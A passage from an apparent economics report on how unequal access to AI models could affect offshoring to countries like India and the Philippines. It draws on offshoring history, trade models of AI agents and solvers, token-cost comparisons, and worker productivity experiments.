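OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that it handles 1–2% of the world's tokens. Developers who use a closed model usually go directly to its maker, and people who type into ChatGPT never pass through OpenRouter. The totals also leave out firms that run open-weight models on their own machines, which makes Chinese models look less common than they are. OpenRouter's figures show that developers who can switch models with one line of code often choose a Chinese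 one, but not which countries those developers work in, so we can't tell from them whether outsourcing firms already rely on Chinese models.

### Agent bills and wages

A $20 subscription is a small expense for an employer in Manila, but an agent that works all day can cost far more. Anthropic (2026) found that conversations in which Claude helps build an app use at least fifteen times as many tokens as typical explanations. Token use also tends to rise with the US wage for the work. Marketing managers in the US earn $80 an hour and editors $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens.

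A hypothetical bill shows why wages matter. Suppose a strong model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. An agent rereads files and its own notes at every step, so it reads more tokens than it writes. If it reads 6 million tokens and writes 400,000 in a working day, it costs $40 a day, or $840 over 21 working days. A model that is 40% cheaper, the discount Axios reported for Kimi K3, would cost $504.

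The table compares these bills with a month's pay, assuming 168 hours of work at $30 an hour in Ohio, $6 in Manila, $5 in Bangalore and $3 in Nairobi. These wages are round numbers, not survey averages.

| Office | Monthly pay | Strong model, share of pay | Cheaper model, share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $5,040 | 17% | 10% |
| Manila | $1,008 | 83% | 50% |
| Bangalore | $840 | 100% | 60% |
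| Nairobi | $504 | 167% | 100% |

If an employer could hire more staff instead, the agent breaks even when it raises a worker's output by the percentage in the table. For the strong model, the Ohio employer needs a gain of 17% and the Nairobi employer needs 167%. It would therefore make sense for many employers in Nairobi to buy less AI, or a weaker model, even if every model were on sale there.

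Uniform token prices also reduce the advantage of low wages. Without AI, a worker in Ohio costs five times as much as one in Manila. With the strong model in both places, the Ohio worker costs $5,880 a month and the Manila worker $1,848, or 3.2 times as much. If Manila has only the cheaper model, its cost falls to $1,512 and the ratio rises to 3.9. Ohio would then be cheaper for the same work only if its better model made each worker there about four times as productive as one in Manila. For most office work, a lag of a few months is unlikely to make that much difference on its own. With ten times as many tokens, though, the strong model would cost $8,400 a month in either place, and wages would matter much less.

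### Unequal use where models are on sale

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. It scales up anonymised activity on its own platforms to the whole population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that where Microsoft has too little data, as in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa, it assigns the country its region's average. The measure also leaves out how much each person uses AI, so an office worker who asks a chatbot an occasional question counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

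Microsoft (2026) put the share of working-age people using AI in the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. The second-quarter figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. In relative terms, however, both rates rose by about 5%, so the North's rate is still roughly 1.8 times the South's.

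Countries that build frontier models do not necessarily lead in using them. The United States ranked 21st in generative AI use in the second quarter, at 33.0%, compared with 64.3% in Singapore. Thailand, in the same region as Singapore, was at 13.4%, according to the Thai news service RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026).

Anthropic's index measures how much Claude is used rather than how many people use it. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 2% of the people and 4% of the use scores 2. In September 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia ranked first in Anthropic's June 2026 figures, with a score above six.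 A low score can also mean that people prefer ChatGPT or a local model, because the index covers only Claude.

A national average can be misleading about outsourcing. India, for example, scores low per person, but Anthropic listed it second to the United States in total use of Claude in January 2026. If 1% of a country's working-age people had outsourcing jobs and used Claude as heavily as people in Singapore, they would add less than 0.05 to the national score. So a country could rank near the bottom even if its outsourcing offices used AI as much as their clients did.

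### Barriers other than the law

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* identifies weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the main constraints on adoption. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI. It also found that the gap in use widens sharply in countries with income per person below $20,000 a year.

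It is hard to tell which of these barriers matters most, because they usually occur together. Anthropic finds that income per person explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries, but richer countries also tend to have better power grids, more graduates and more money for subscriptions. The evidence on language is somewhat better. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Other differences between countries could still explain part of that result.

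Outsourcing offices have already overcome most of these barriers. A company that answers calls for an American insurer needed reliable power, a fast connection and staff who work in English to win the contract. Its remaining obstacles are the cost of tokens and its clients' rules about which AI tools may handle their data. Small firms that serve local customers face nearly all of the barriers. The World Bank recommends "small AI" for them, meaning affordable tools for specific tasks in local languages. Many of these tools do not need a frontier model.

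## What does the history of offshoring show about why knowledge work moves?

Outsourcing offices always paid low wages, but they took decades to attract much work. In 1994 Indian programmers and systems analysts earned less than a tenth of what their American counterparts earned, according to Saxenian's *Bangalore* (2001). In 1995 India still had only 0.5% of world exports of information technology. Large amounts of work moved only after Indian companies had the same computers as their clients, fast connections to those clients and a reputation among American managers.

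### How software work moved to India

For decades the Indian government pursued economic self-reliance and kept foreign technology expensive. According to Communications of the ACM's *Emerging Markets*, import duties on computers reached almost 300% in the 1960s and 1970s, and IBM sold refurbished, outdated machines in India because most companies could afford nothing better. IBM left in 1978 after refusing to give up majority ownership of its Indian subsidiary. Indian programmers then had to work with a mix of imported machines, and many learned Unix, an operating system that ran on different makes of computer. When Unix became popular elsewhere in the 1990s, this skill became scarce and valuable.

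New policies in India in 1984 and 1986 cut duties and let companies import software freely, but communication with clients remained difficult. The American chipmaker Texas Instruments set up a satellite link in Bangalore in the mid-1980s, which involved removing or breaking 25 government rules, Saxenian reports. Companies without a link sent their programmers to the client's offices, usually in the United States, a practice known as body shopping. The contract fixed the amount of code in advance, and the client paid by the line. Software exports grew from $28 million in 1985 to $481 million in 1995.

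The programming itself moved to India gradually. From 1990 the Indian government opened software technology parks, which offered tax exemptions, reliable electricity and guaranteed satellite links. In 1992 it ended import licences for equipment, so Indian companies could buy the computers their clients used and change the clients' software from India. In 1993 the United States made it harder and more expensive to bring in foreign programmers, and some companies began to split their teams between the client's offices and India. The move was slow, according to Communications of the ACM, because body shopping still saved clients a lot of money and kept the programmers close to them.

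The year-2000 problem then brought in many new clients. Old programs often stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Many were written in COBOL, which too few programmers outside India still knew. Indian companies earned $560 million from repairing these programs in 1998–99, about a fifth of the country's software exports, according to domain-b's *Nasscom on Indian software industry*. Tech Monitor put total software exports that year at $2.65 billion. Both figures come from NASSCOM, the industry's own association. The repairs were over by early 2000, but exports kept growing, and in the 2001 recession American companies sent more work to India to cut costs.

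In 2021–22 India exported $106.2 billion of computer services and $50.5 billion of call-centre, back-office and similar services, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports*. Computer services exports had grown roughly 17% a year for 23 years, if the earlier NASSCOM figure is comparable. Indian companies did 88.8% of their export work off-site, up from 82.8% five years earlier, and the rest at clients' premises, according to Telecom Live's *Exports of Indian software services increased to 88.8% in FY22*.

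### Visas and returning engineers

Many Indian programmers worked in the United States on the H-1B, a temporary visa for specialised jobs. Congress raised the annual cap on these visas from 65,000 to 195,000 in steps around the turn of the century, then let it fall back to 65,000 in 2004.

Khanna and Morales (2024), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, argue that American H-1B visas helped to build India's IT industry. The prospect of an American salary led Indian students to choose computing. The cap on visas kept many of them in India, and others returned when their visas expired, so Indian companies could hire people with the skills American clients wanted.

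Khanna and Morales tested the link between visas and skills by comparing enrolment in different subjects at 437 Indian colleges between 2000 and 2010. They used LinkedIn profiles to count each course's earlier graduates working in the United States. When Congress raised the visa cap, enrolment grew faster in the courses with more alumni there. Their estimates imply that doubling the cap would raise enrolment by an extra 9% to 13% in a course whose American links were one standard deviation stronger than another's. Congress set the cap for domestic reasons, so a change in Indian students' tastes is unlikely to explain the difference in growth.

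The effect on the whole industry is harder to measure because estimating it requires a model of both economies. Khanna and Morales simulated the years 1995 to 2010 with half as many Indian migrants. India's actual IT output in 2010 was 25% higher than in the simulation, and American IT output was 1% higher. The additional migration also reduced the number of US-born computer scientists by about 4%, as some chose other occupations. By this estimate, India would still have produced four-fifths of its actual IT output with half the migration, so visas were an important cause but not the main one.

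Their account may overstate how quickly the software industry became important to India. They put software at 2% of Indian exports in 1995 and 26% by the turn of the century, but NASSCOM put the share at 5% in 1998–99 and did not expect it to reach 25% until 2003. They say India overtook the United States in software exports in the mid-2000s.

The American limit on foreign workers kept some programmers out of the United States, and as a result some of the programming moved to India. The limit's supporters probably did not want this.

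### Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippines entered the market later, with work that depended on speech. English was widely spoken there after almost half a century of American rule. In the 1990s the government opened the telephone market to competition, which made international calls cheaper. A 1995 law gave tax breaks to exporters in special economic zones, which could later be as small as a single office building.

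Philippine call centres employed a few thousand people in 2000. By 2011 they employed about 400,000, compared with about 350,000 in India, according to industry estimates. The whole Philippine outsourcing industry, including back-office work, employed about 1.6 million people in 2022 and earned about $32 billion.

Companies moved some of their calls from India to the Philippines because American customers found Filipino agents easier to understand, even though India was at least as cheap. A difference in quality was enough to move work between two low-wage countries, but the shift took about a decade. A similar comparison, between two offshoring cities with different access to AI, would best show whether unequal access has an effect.

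### What makes a task movable

A task is easy to send abroad if the buyer can specify it in advance, receive the work electronically and check it from a distance. Processing routine insurance claims meets all three conditions. The insurer can write down its rules, the claim form is electronic, and a supervisor in Ohio can recheck a sample of the decisions. Pricing a complicated policy is harder to specify, and a mistake may not show up for years. An inspector has to visit a damaged roof in person.

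These conditions apply to individual tasks more than to whole industries. A bank may send its customer calls to Manila but keep its relationships with borrowers at home, as Jensen and Kletzer (2010) note in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*. They used a US government database of what each job involves to score occupations on eleven activities. Handling information and using computers raised the score, while caring for people, inspecting equipment, making decisions and thinking creatively lowered it. About 27% of employment in service occupations was in the most movable group.

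One attempt to identify tradable services measured how unevenly jobs are spread across the United States. Seattle, for example, has far more software publishing than its own residents need, so it must sell software to other places. This method needs no judgement about individual jobs, but it makes odd mistakes. Manicurists appear tradable because they cluster in big cities. Business support services, which include call centres, appear untradable because they are spread evenly around the country, even though this work was moving to Manila.

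A task can meet all three conditions and still stay in its home country for legal reasons. An X-ray is as easy to send as a claim form, but anyone reading it for an American hospital generally needs an American medical licence. Frank Levy and Kyoung-Hee Yu studied the supposed offshoring of radiology to India and considered it an urban myth.

### Forecasts of offshorable jobs

In the best-known forecast, *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were or would become potentially offshorable within a decade or two. That was 29 to 38 million jobs, including most factory work.

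He and an assistant sorted 817 occupations by asking a few questions about each. If the job had to be done at a particular place in the United States, as a child care worker's does, they classed it as highly non-offshorable. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues, and if so, whether the whole team had to be in the country. Programmers and data entry clerks could work anywhere, so they scored 100 out of 100 for offshorability. A job's score had almost no correlation with its typical level of education (0.08) or its wages (0.01).

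The scores were subjective, so Blinder asked a human resources professional to score the same occupations independently. The two agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73%. A later household survey supported the overall figure, with roughly 25% of American jobs offshorable on every measure tried (Blinder and Krueger 2009, *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*).

Blinder cautioned that only a fraction of these jobs would actually leave. The consultancy Forrester had forecast that the United States would lose 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015. That forecast is hard to check because nobody kept a reliable count of offshored jobs.

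Jensen and Kletzer (2008), in *"Fear" and Offshoring*, thought that low-wage countries would compete for only about a third of tradable service jobs. They reasoned from manufacturing, where Chinese wages were far below American ones, but China's exports to the United States were concentrated in low-wage, labour-intensive goods such as clothing and furniture, while aircraft and chemicals faced little low-wage competition. They expected services to divide in the same way, with the United States keeping and exporting the more skilled work. They estimated that 15 to 20 million jobs were at risk in total, about 40% of them in manufacturing, which leaves 9 to 12 million in services.

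### What happened to the jobs

A decade later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's scores with job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. The jobs Blinder considered easiest to move had grown as fast as those he considered hardest, but they had seen the largest increase in people working from home. The technology that made these jobs movable had often moved them from offices to homes within the United States.

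Ozimek wrote this for Upwork, a freelance marketplace that benefits from remote work, but the job figures come from a Census Bureau survey. Demand for programmers grew so quickly that employment could rise in both countries, though, and American employment might have risen faster without offshoring. Blinder had suggested that highly offshorable occupations would grow more slowly than official projections implied, but there is no sign of this in Ozimek's data.

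The size of the offshore industry gives another rough check. By NASSCOM's count, India's technology industry employed about five million people by 2022. The Indian and Philippine industries together employed fewer than seven million, and they served customers all over the world. Even if each of these workers had replaced an American, the total would be below the 9 to 12 million service jobs that Jensen and Kletzer thought were at risk.

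Amiti and Wei (2009), in *Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses*, looked for job losses in US manufacturing between 1992 and 2000. They estimated how much each industry relied on imported services, such as computing, finance and business services. Because no data showed which industry bought which import, they multiplied each industry's spending on a service by the share of that service the whole country imported. In 2000, for example, business services made up 12% of manufacturers' inputs and the country imported 2.2% of its business services, so imported business services came to about 0.3% of inputs.

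Amiti and Wei found that service offshoring reduced employment by about 0.4% when they divided manufacturing into 450 industries. The effect disappeared when they used 96 broader industries, which suggests that people who lost jobs in one narrow industry found them in a similar one. Their companion paper, *Service Offshoring and Productivity*, attributes about 10% of the growth in manufacturing's output per worker over the same years to service offshoring. Both results come from a time when offshoring was tiny, and neither covers the banks and insurers that sent much of the work abroad.

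Offshoring may have lowered wages even where jobs stayed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Characteristics of Offshorable Jobs* argues that the availability of foreign workers weakens an employee's position even if the employer never hires them. Blinder found some evidence for this. In 2004, wages in the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs were about 14% lower than in other jobs with similar levels of education, although his comparison left out the least offshorable jobs.

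### What kept work in place

Buyers paid a great deal to avoid distant suppliers. For much of the 1990s, American companies could have hired ten Indian programmers for the wages of one American, but most did not. Jensen and Kletzer name language, culture and regulation among the barriers to offshoring. Upwork shows clients freelancers' ratings and protects payments through escrow, but in 2019 its American clients still hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, though not necessarily a majority. Ozimek attributes this partly to a shared language and culture.

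Clustering also holds work in place. Insurance companies gather in Hartford, Connecticut, because specialised staff and suppliers are already there, and each new company makes the city more useful to the next. Clusters like this once kept work in the United States, but Bangalore and Manila now have their own. A client that leaves Manila gives up a large pool of experienced staff.

This inertia would protect offshore suppliers if unequal access made American firms slightly cheaper. In the earlier claims example, a cut-off made processing a claim only five cents cheaper in Ohio than in Manila. Companies that hesitated for years over far larger savings are unlikely to move a working contract for that. The difference would matter more for new contracts, where the client has no existing supplier to leave.

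The Indian case also suggests that suppliers need tools comparable to their clients'. Offshore programming grew after 1992 partly because Indian companies could finally buy the same computers as their clients. If an American insurer redesigned its claims process around a model unavailable in Manila, an office there might be unable to do the work at any price. Tools that a country adopts out of necessity can later become an advantage, as Unix did for Indian programmers, which is a reason for some optimism that open-weight models could do the same.

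### Where the comparison with AI fails

No foreign government could take away a programmer's training, but a model's provider can end access within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Losing a model is therefore much faster than any change in the history of offshoring, although losing the contract may still take years. A client that feared another order might move some work in advance.

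The Indian and Philippine offshoring industries grew because each hour of work was cheaper there. That advantage shrinks as AI agents, which earn no wage, take over more of a job.

Work could also return faster than it left. Bringing a claims office of 1,000 people back to Ohio once meant hiring and training 1,000 people there. If agents processed the claims, the insurer would need only about 133 people to check them, as in the earlier example, and it could copy the agents' instructions to the Ohio office in a day. Legal responsibility and rules on customer data would still slow the move, because they apply whether a person or an agent processes the claim.

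The tasks that are easiest to send abroad are often the easiest to give to an agent. A company that has written down the rules for a job, put its records online and learned to check the results has already done much of the preparation for automating it. In 2007 Blinder could still distinguish between the two, using the example of a pharmaceutical scientist, whose job could move abroad but was probably not routine enough for a computer. Agents can now do some non-routine work, so more of the jobs on his list face competition from both foreign workers and machines. His estimates assumed steady improvements in communication and no technological breakthroughs, so they are a poor guide to what will happen to those jobs.

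## What does economic theory predict?

Economists have begun to model trade in knowledge work when firms can rent machines that do some of it. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) has the model closest to the question of unequal access. It divides the world into an advanced and an emerging region and puts all the compute in the advanced one. It builds on their earlier single-country model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, which explains who does which work and for what pay.

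### Workers and solvers

In the single-country model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems, from 0 to 1, that they can solve alone. Each job, such as settling a claim, takes one period and contains one problem. A clerk with knowledge 0.6 who works alone therefore settles six claims in ten and gets stuck on the other four.

A stuck clerk can ask someone more knowledgeable, whom Ide and Talamàs call a solver. Each question takes the solver a fixed fraction *h* of a period, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. If the clerks have knowledge *z*, a fully occupied solver can support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) of them. If *h* is 0.5 and *z* is 0.6, the solver can support five clerks. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, the team settles an average of 4.5 claims per period, compared with 3.9 if all six people worked alone.

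Competition between firms sorts the least knowledgeable people into worker roles and the most knowledgeable into solver roles. The best solvers lead the best workers, because those workers ask fewer questions, so a solver can support more of them.

Ide and Talamàs model AI as a technology that turns compute into agents that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can fill either role as well as an equally knowledgeable person, while a non-autonomous one can only advise. They assume that jobs never run out and that compute is plentiful relative to human time. Some autonomous agents must then work alone, so an agent's rent equals what it produces alone. An agent with knowledge 0.6 rents for 0.6 claims per period.

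AI is "basic" if its knowledge matches that of a pre-AI worker, and "sophisticated" ("advanced" in the earlier paper) if it matches that of a pre-AI solver. Basic AI makes routine labour cheap and plentiful, so some human workers move up into problem-solving. Sophisticated AI makes advice cheap, so some human solvers move down into routine work.

The effect on pay depends heavily on autonomy. Suppose people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *h* is one half and the AI's knowledge is 0.6. That AI is basic, because before AI everyone below about 0.76 is a worker. The formulas in the paper then imply these incomes, in claims per period, for a clerk who can solve nothing alone and an expert with knowledge 0.9:

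| | Clerk (0) | Expert (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| Autonomous AI | 0.32 | 1.50 |
| Advice-only AI | 0.60 | 0.93 |

With autonomous AI, the expert supervises five agents. Each settles 0.9 claims with the expert's help and costs 0.6, which leaves the expert 1.50. The clerk loses a little because the best solvers now supervise agents, leaving weaker ones to help people. With advice-only AI, spare compute has no use and its price falls to zero, so the clerk gets free advice and keeps the whole 0.60, while the expert has to compete with that advice. Restricting AI to advice therefore lowers total output but divides it more evenly.

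### Trade between the two regions

Before AI, solvers in Ohio support clerks in Manila, so the advanced region exports problem-solving. Its net exports are the solver time it supplies minus the solver time its own workers use. Because all the chips are in the advanced region, every AI agent adds to that region's workforce.

In an invented example of how AI changes the balance, each region has 100 people, and every routine worker, human or machine, takes up a quarter of a solver's time.

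| | Before AI | Basic AI | Sophisticated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solvers, emerging region | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Human solvers, advanced region | 36 | 44 | 28 |
| AI solvers, advanced region | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Solvers needed by the advanced region's people | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Solvers needed by its AI workers | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Advanced region's net exports of solvers | 20 | 10 | 25 |

With basic AI, 80 agents join the advanced region's routine workforce and occupy 20 solvers, leaving fewer for Manila. Manila also needs fewer, because eight of its clerks have become solvers. IESE Business School describes the same shift as emerging economies taking on agents as extra workers while their most competent staff move up. If enough staff moved up, Manila's experts would supervise agents running in Virginia, and the emerging region would become the exporter of problem-solving.

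Sophisticated AI adds solvers to the advanced region who need people to supervise. Everyone in the emerging region then does routine work under foreign supervision. In the full model, some sophisticated agents also do routine work for the very best experts, which has the opposite effect, but Ide and Talamàs find that the advanced region's net exports still rise. In slides for a Vienna conference in May 2025, they write that basic AI reduces offshoring and sophisticated AI increases it.

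This contradicts the usual expectation that better AI is worse for outsourcing countries. The direction of the effect depends on how AI compares with local staff, and the same model can count as basic in one country and sophisticated in another. In a country with fewer highly educated people, a person needs less knowledge to become a solver. If Ohio and Manila are treated as separate economies, an agent with knowledge 0.6 might work as a clerk in Ohio and as an expert in Manila.

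The model predicts only the direction of changes. The *Replication Code* (2025) published with the two-region paper runs only the model's computations and uses no outside data, so it can't show how many contracts would move or how good an AI must be to count as sophisticated in practice.

### A ban on autonomous AI in one region

Ide and Talamàs also examine rules that allow AI to advise but not to work by itself. A worldwide rule shifts the gains from AI towards lower-skilled workers. The same rule in the emerging region alone does little for lower-skilled workers and harms the most knowledgeable people there.

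The price of compute explains much of the difference. Under a worldwide ban, an agent that isn't advising anyone is useless, so advice costs nothing and the clerk in the pay example earns 0.60. Under a regional ban, agents in the advanced region can still work alone and earn 0.6 each, so anyone in Manila must pay 0.6 for the same compute, even to use it only for advice. One agent can advise two clerks who know nothing themselves. Together they settle 1.2 claims and pay 0.6 for the agent, which leaves 0.30 each. That is half what they would earn under a worldwide ban, and less than the 0.36 they earned with human help before AI.

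The ban also does not protect these clerks from competition, because a Philippine law cannot stop agents in Virginia from processing claims for American insurers. In the Vienna slides, Ide and Talamàs conclude that only countries where the compute is located can meaningfully regulate autonomy.

The ban would directly reduce the incomes of Manila's experts. They would lose the most from a policy meant to protect ordinary workers, and they are the people best placed to build a local industry around AI. With autonomous AI, an expert with knowledge 0.9 could earn 1.50 by supervising five agents. Under the ban, the expert has to lead people instead, and many other experts are looking for staff too. The expert's income would be between 1.50 and the 0.90 that an expert can make alone, depending on how many clerks are available and whether Manila's experts can lead teams abroad.

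### When a supplier refuses to sell

In the model, the emerging region's own government bans autonomous AI agents. An American order or a company's refusal to supply AI would also keep those agents out of Manila, but it would cut off AI advice as well.

Being refused access to AI matters little to the clerk when the AI is basic, because asking a person pays at least as well, but it matters more when the AI is sophisticated. If the AI's knowledge is 0.85, a clerk with no knowledge who pays for its advice earns about 0.43, compared with 0.36 before AI. A refusal could therefore hurt lower-skilled workers too, and the possible loss grows as AI improves.

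Trade could soften this loss. If AI agents answered the questions that American clerks used to ask experts, those experts could answer questions from Manila instead. An office that lost the model but kept its American client would then still get help from them, but an office serving Philippine customers would have no link to them.

A rule that barred only Philippine companies from using frontier AI would also encourage Manila's best claims experts to take jobs in an American insurer's own Manila office, where they could still supervise AI agents. They would keep much of their gain from AI, and the local outsourcing company would lose its best staff.

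The ban and the refusal both look less damaging if firms in Manila can use another model. Ide and Talamàs show in their single-country paper that when several AIs need similar amounts of compute, firms use only the most knowledgeable, and that they use a weaker one only if it needs much less compute. A cut-off changes this because firms in Manila can no longer choose the best AI.

Suppose they have an open-weight model with knowledge 0.55 instead of 0.6. The chips still cost 0.6, because somebody else could rent them to run the better model. The expert can supervise 4.4 agents instead of five, because the weaker agents need help with more problems, and earns about 1.33 instead of 1.50. That is 11% less, but still more than the 1.14 the expert earned before AI. The size of the loss depends on the gap of 0.05 between the two models, which is an invented number. A legal ban on autonomous AI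 would rule out the open-weight agents too, so it could cost the expert more than an American refusal would.

### Fees paid abroad

Even with full access, a country without frontier developers has to pay foreigners for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) treats AI as an input that a country imports from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge each firm a fixed access fee and a fee per unit of use, and both fees leave the country.

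In their main model, one sector adopts AI and no longer needs unskilled workers, who move to the rest of the economy and push down wages there. The change in the country's real income is the product of three effects: lower production costs, fewer firms and products because of the access fee, and the change in national income. Suppose households spend half their money on the sector that adopts AI, and AI cuts its unit costs by a fifth. That alone raises real income by 12%. If the access fee equals a quarter of a firm's other fixed costs, and customers switch fairly readily between products, having fewer firms and products lowers real income by about 5%. The country then loses overall if the fees and lower wages reduce national income by more than about 5%.

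Low wages limit what the supplier can charge. If it charges only for use, a firm will pay at most the wages of the unskilled labour that AI replaces. In the claims example, that is 75 cents a claim in Manila and $3.00 in Ohio. That maximum falls further once many firms adopt AI and dismissed clerks accept lower pay. When the supplier is free to choose, it usually charges the maximum. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the supplier will raise the other.

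Athey and Scott Morton describe a "double harm" to displaced workers, who lose when AI is cheap enough to replace them and usually lose again if the monopolist later raises its price, because goods become more expensive and the old jobs do not return. But if firms elsewhere need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, unskilled workers may gain from a higher AI price.

A cut-off is the extreme case of a price rise, and simpler models represent it as an infinite price. If a country had already replaced its clerks with AI, a cut-off would leave it without the AI and, for some time, without people to do the work. Athey and Scott Morton similarly warn that a country could lose skills that are costly to rebuild and could depend on a provider under a hostile government's control. Competing suppliers and open models would reduce the threat of both price rises and cut-offs.

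Their main model leaves out services sold abroad, so it can't directly show whether contracts would move between countries, although they expect that traded services such as call-centre outsourcing may shrink materially. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) also treats AI as imported capital whose price foreigners can change, in a model fitted to a typical Latin American economy where about half of employment is informal. Informal work cushions the shock in that model, but displaced workers in poorer countries may find other work that isn't as good.

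### The IMF's simulation of limited access

Cerutti and colleagues simulated how reduced access to AI would affect whole economies. They adjusted a plausible productivity gain from AI for each region's exposure, preparedness and access, with an access index of 1 meaning there are no barriers.

Countries benefit unequally even when all of them have full access to frontier AI. If the productivity gain is large, output after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States than it would otherwise be, 4.4% higher in the European Union and Switzerland, and 3.5% higher in China. Other emerging markets gain 3.0% to 3.2% and low-income countries 2.7%. With a smaller productivity gain, all these figures are about a third as large.

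The limited-access scenario halves the index for low-income countries and all emerging markets except China. Gains in these countries fall by about one percentage point on average. The loss is larger in emerging markets than in low-income countries because emerging markets have more jobs that AI can affect and are better prepared to use it.

In the simulation, growth in the advanced economies and China hardly changed. If a lot of work had moved to them from the restricted countries, they should have gained. But Cerutti and colleagues limited such movement by assuming that buyers in the sector most exposed to AI, which includes finance and telecommunications, are slow to switch between countries. If one region's services become 10% more expensive than another's, buyers reduce their relative purchases by only about 6%. In the claims example, the whole contract moves as soon as Ohio is cheaper.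 Offshoring history suggests that buyers' actual response is somewhere between the two.

The simulation also leaves out foreign ownership and does not explicitly model unemployment, so it misses AI profits that flow abroad and clerks who find no new job. Its assumption that access is halved covers chips, data and infrastructure as a whole, so it is not an estimate of the effect of losing one company's models.

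The other models leave out the effect of exchange rates. AI raises productivity in American services that are rarely traded internationally, such as healthcare and education. Their prices fall relative to prices abroad, and the dollar loses value in real terms, most of all against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries. This makes American exports cheaper, which could remove some of Manila's cost advantage even if its firms have the same AI as their American competitors.

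### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that all compute is in the advanced region is a reasonable simplification for now. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but calls the lead fragile. If large data centres open in Malaysia or India, agents running there will count towards the emerging region's workforce, and basic AI could then increase that region's exports of routine work. The rent for the chips would still go to their owner, which might be an American cloud company, so hosting compute may raise a country's recorded exports more than its income.

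The assumption that an AI agent perfectly replaces a person of equal knowledge is less realistic. Ide and Talamàs themselves mention Harvey, a legal tool that reviews documents but can't deal with clients or argue in court. Measuring knowledge with a single number also leaves out how much AI's ability varies by task. The same AI system could be sophisticated at reading contracts and basic at calming an angry customer, so it could have opposite effects on the trade of a law support office and a call centre in the same city.

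AI may also make it easier to ask for help, for example by translating a question or summarising a file. The single-country paper treats this as a separate effect, which lets the best solvers lead larger teams and always moves people from problem-solving into routine work. Between countries, easier communication would probably favour offshoring, because distance and language make a Manila clerk's question harder to answer.

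The prediction that sophisticated AI increases offshoring depends most on the assumption that jobs never run out. Ide and Talamàs extend the single-country model so that there is more compute than available jobs, and everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. Cheng expects something close to this if AI systems can act as "drop-in remote workers", since they would undercut low-wage staff everywhere. The assumption may hold for some services and not others. An insurer has only as many claims to process as its customers make, however cheap processing becomes. Demand for software has no such limit, and it kept growing while much of the programming moved to India.

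## How much does AI, and a better AI, raise output?

Experiments with workers provide the figures that Ide and Talamàs's model lacks. Most of these experiments compare people who have an AI model with people who have none. But a Manila office cut off from frontier AI would still have a weaker model, so the most relevant experiments for unequal access give similar workers AI models of different quality.

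### The first experiments

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed 5,179 customer support agents, many of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant suggested replies while they chatted with customers. Their company introduced it in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). New and less skilled agents gained most, and *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of the field, notes that the most skilled and experienced gained little.

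The assistant ran on a model from 2020 or 2021. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, estimates that training it took about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models of 2024. Merali extrapolates that a 2024 model would have raised the agents' output by about 25%, but nobody reran the study to check.

Other early experiments found large gains. In 2023 Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT raised productivity on professional writing tasks by roughly 40%. Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished a set task much faster with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), Cui and colleagues also found gains in software companies, but the size depended heavily on the setting.

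### Giving workers better or worse models

Merali hired 300 professional translators through Freelancer and Fiverr, two online marketplaces where clients can hire people in other countries. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator first did one text unaided, then five more with one of 13 AI models or no AI, assigned at random. Professional translators graded the results out of seven, and a grade of at least six earned a bonus.

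Translators without AI took about ten minutes per text and those with any model took just under seven, so they could translate about 45% more per hour. Each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model cut the time per text by a further 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point.

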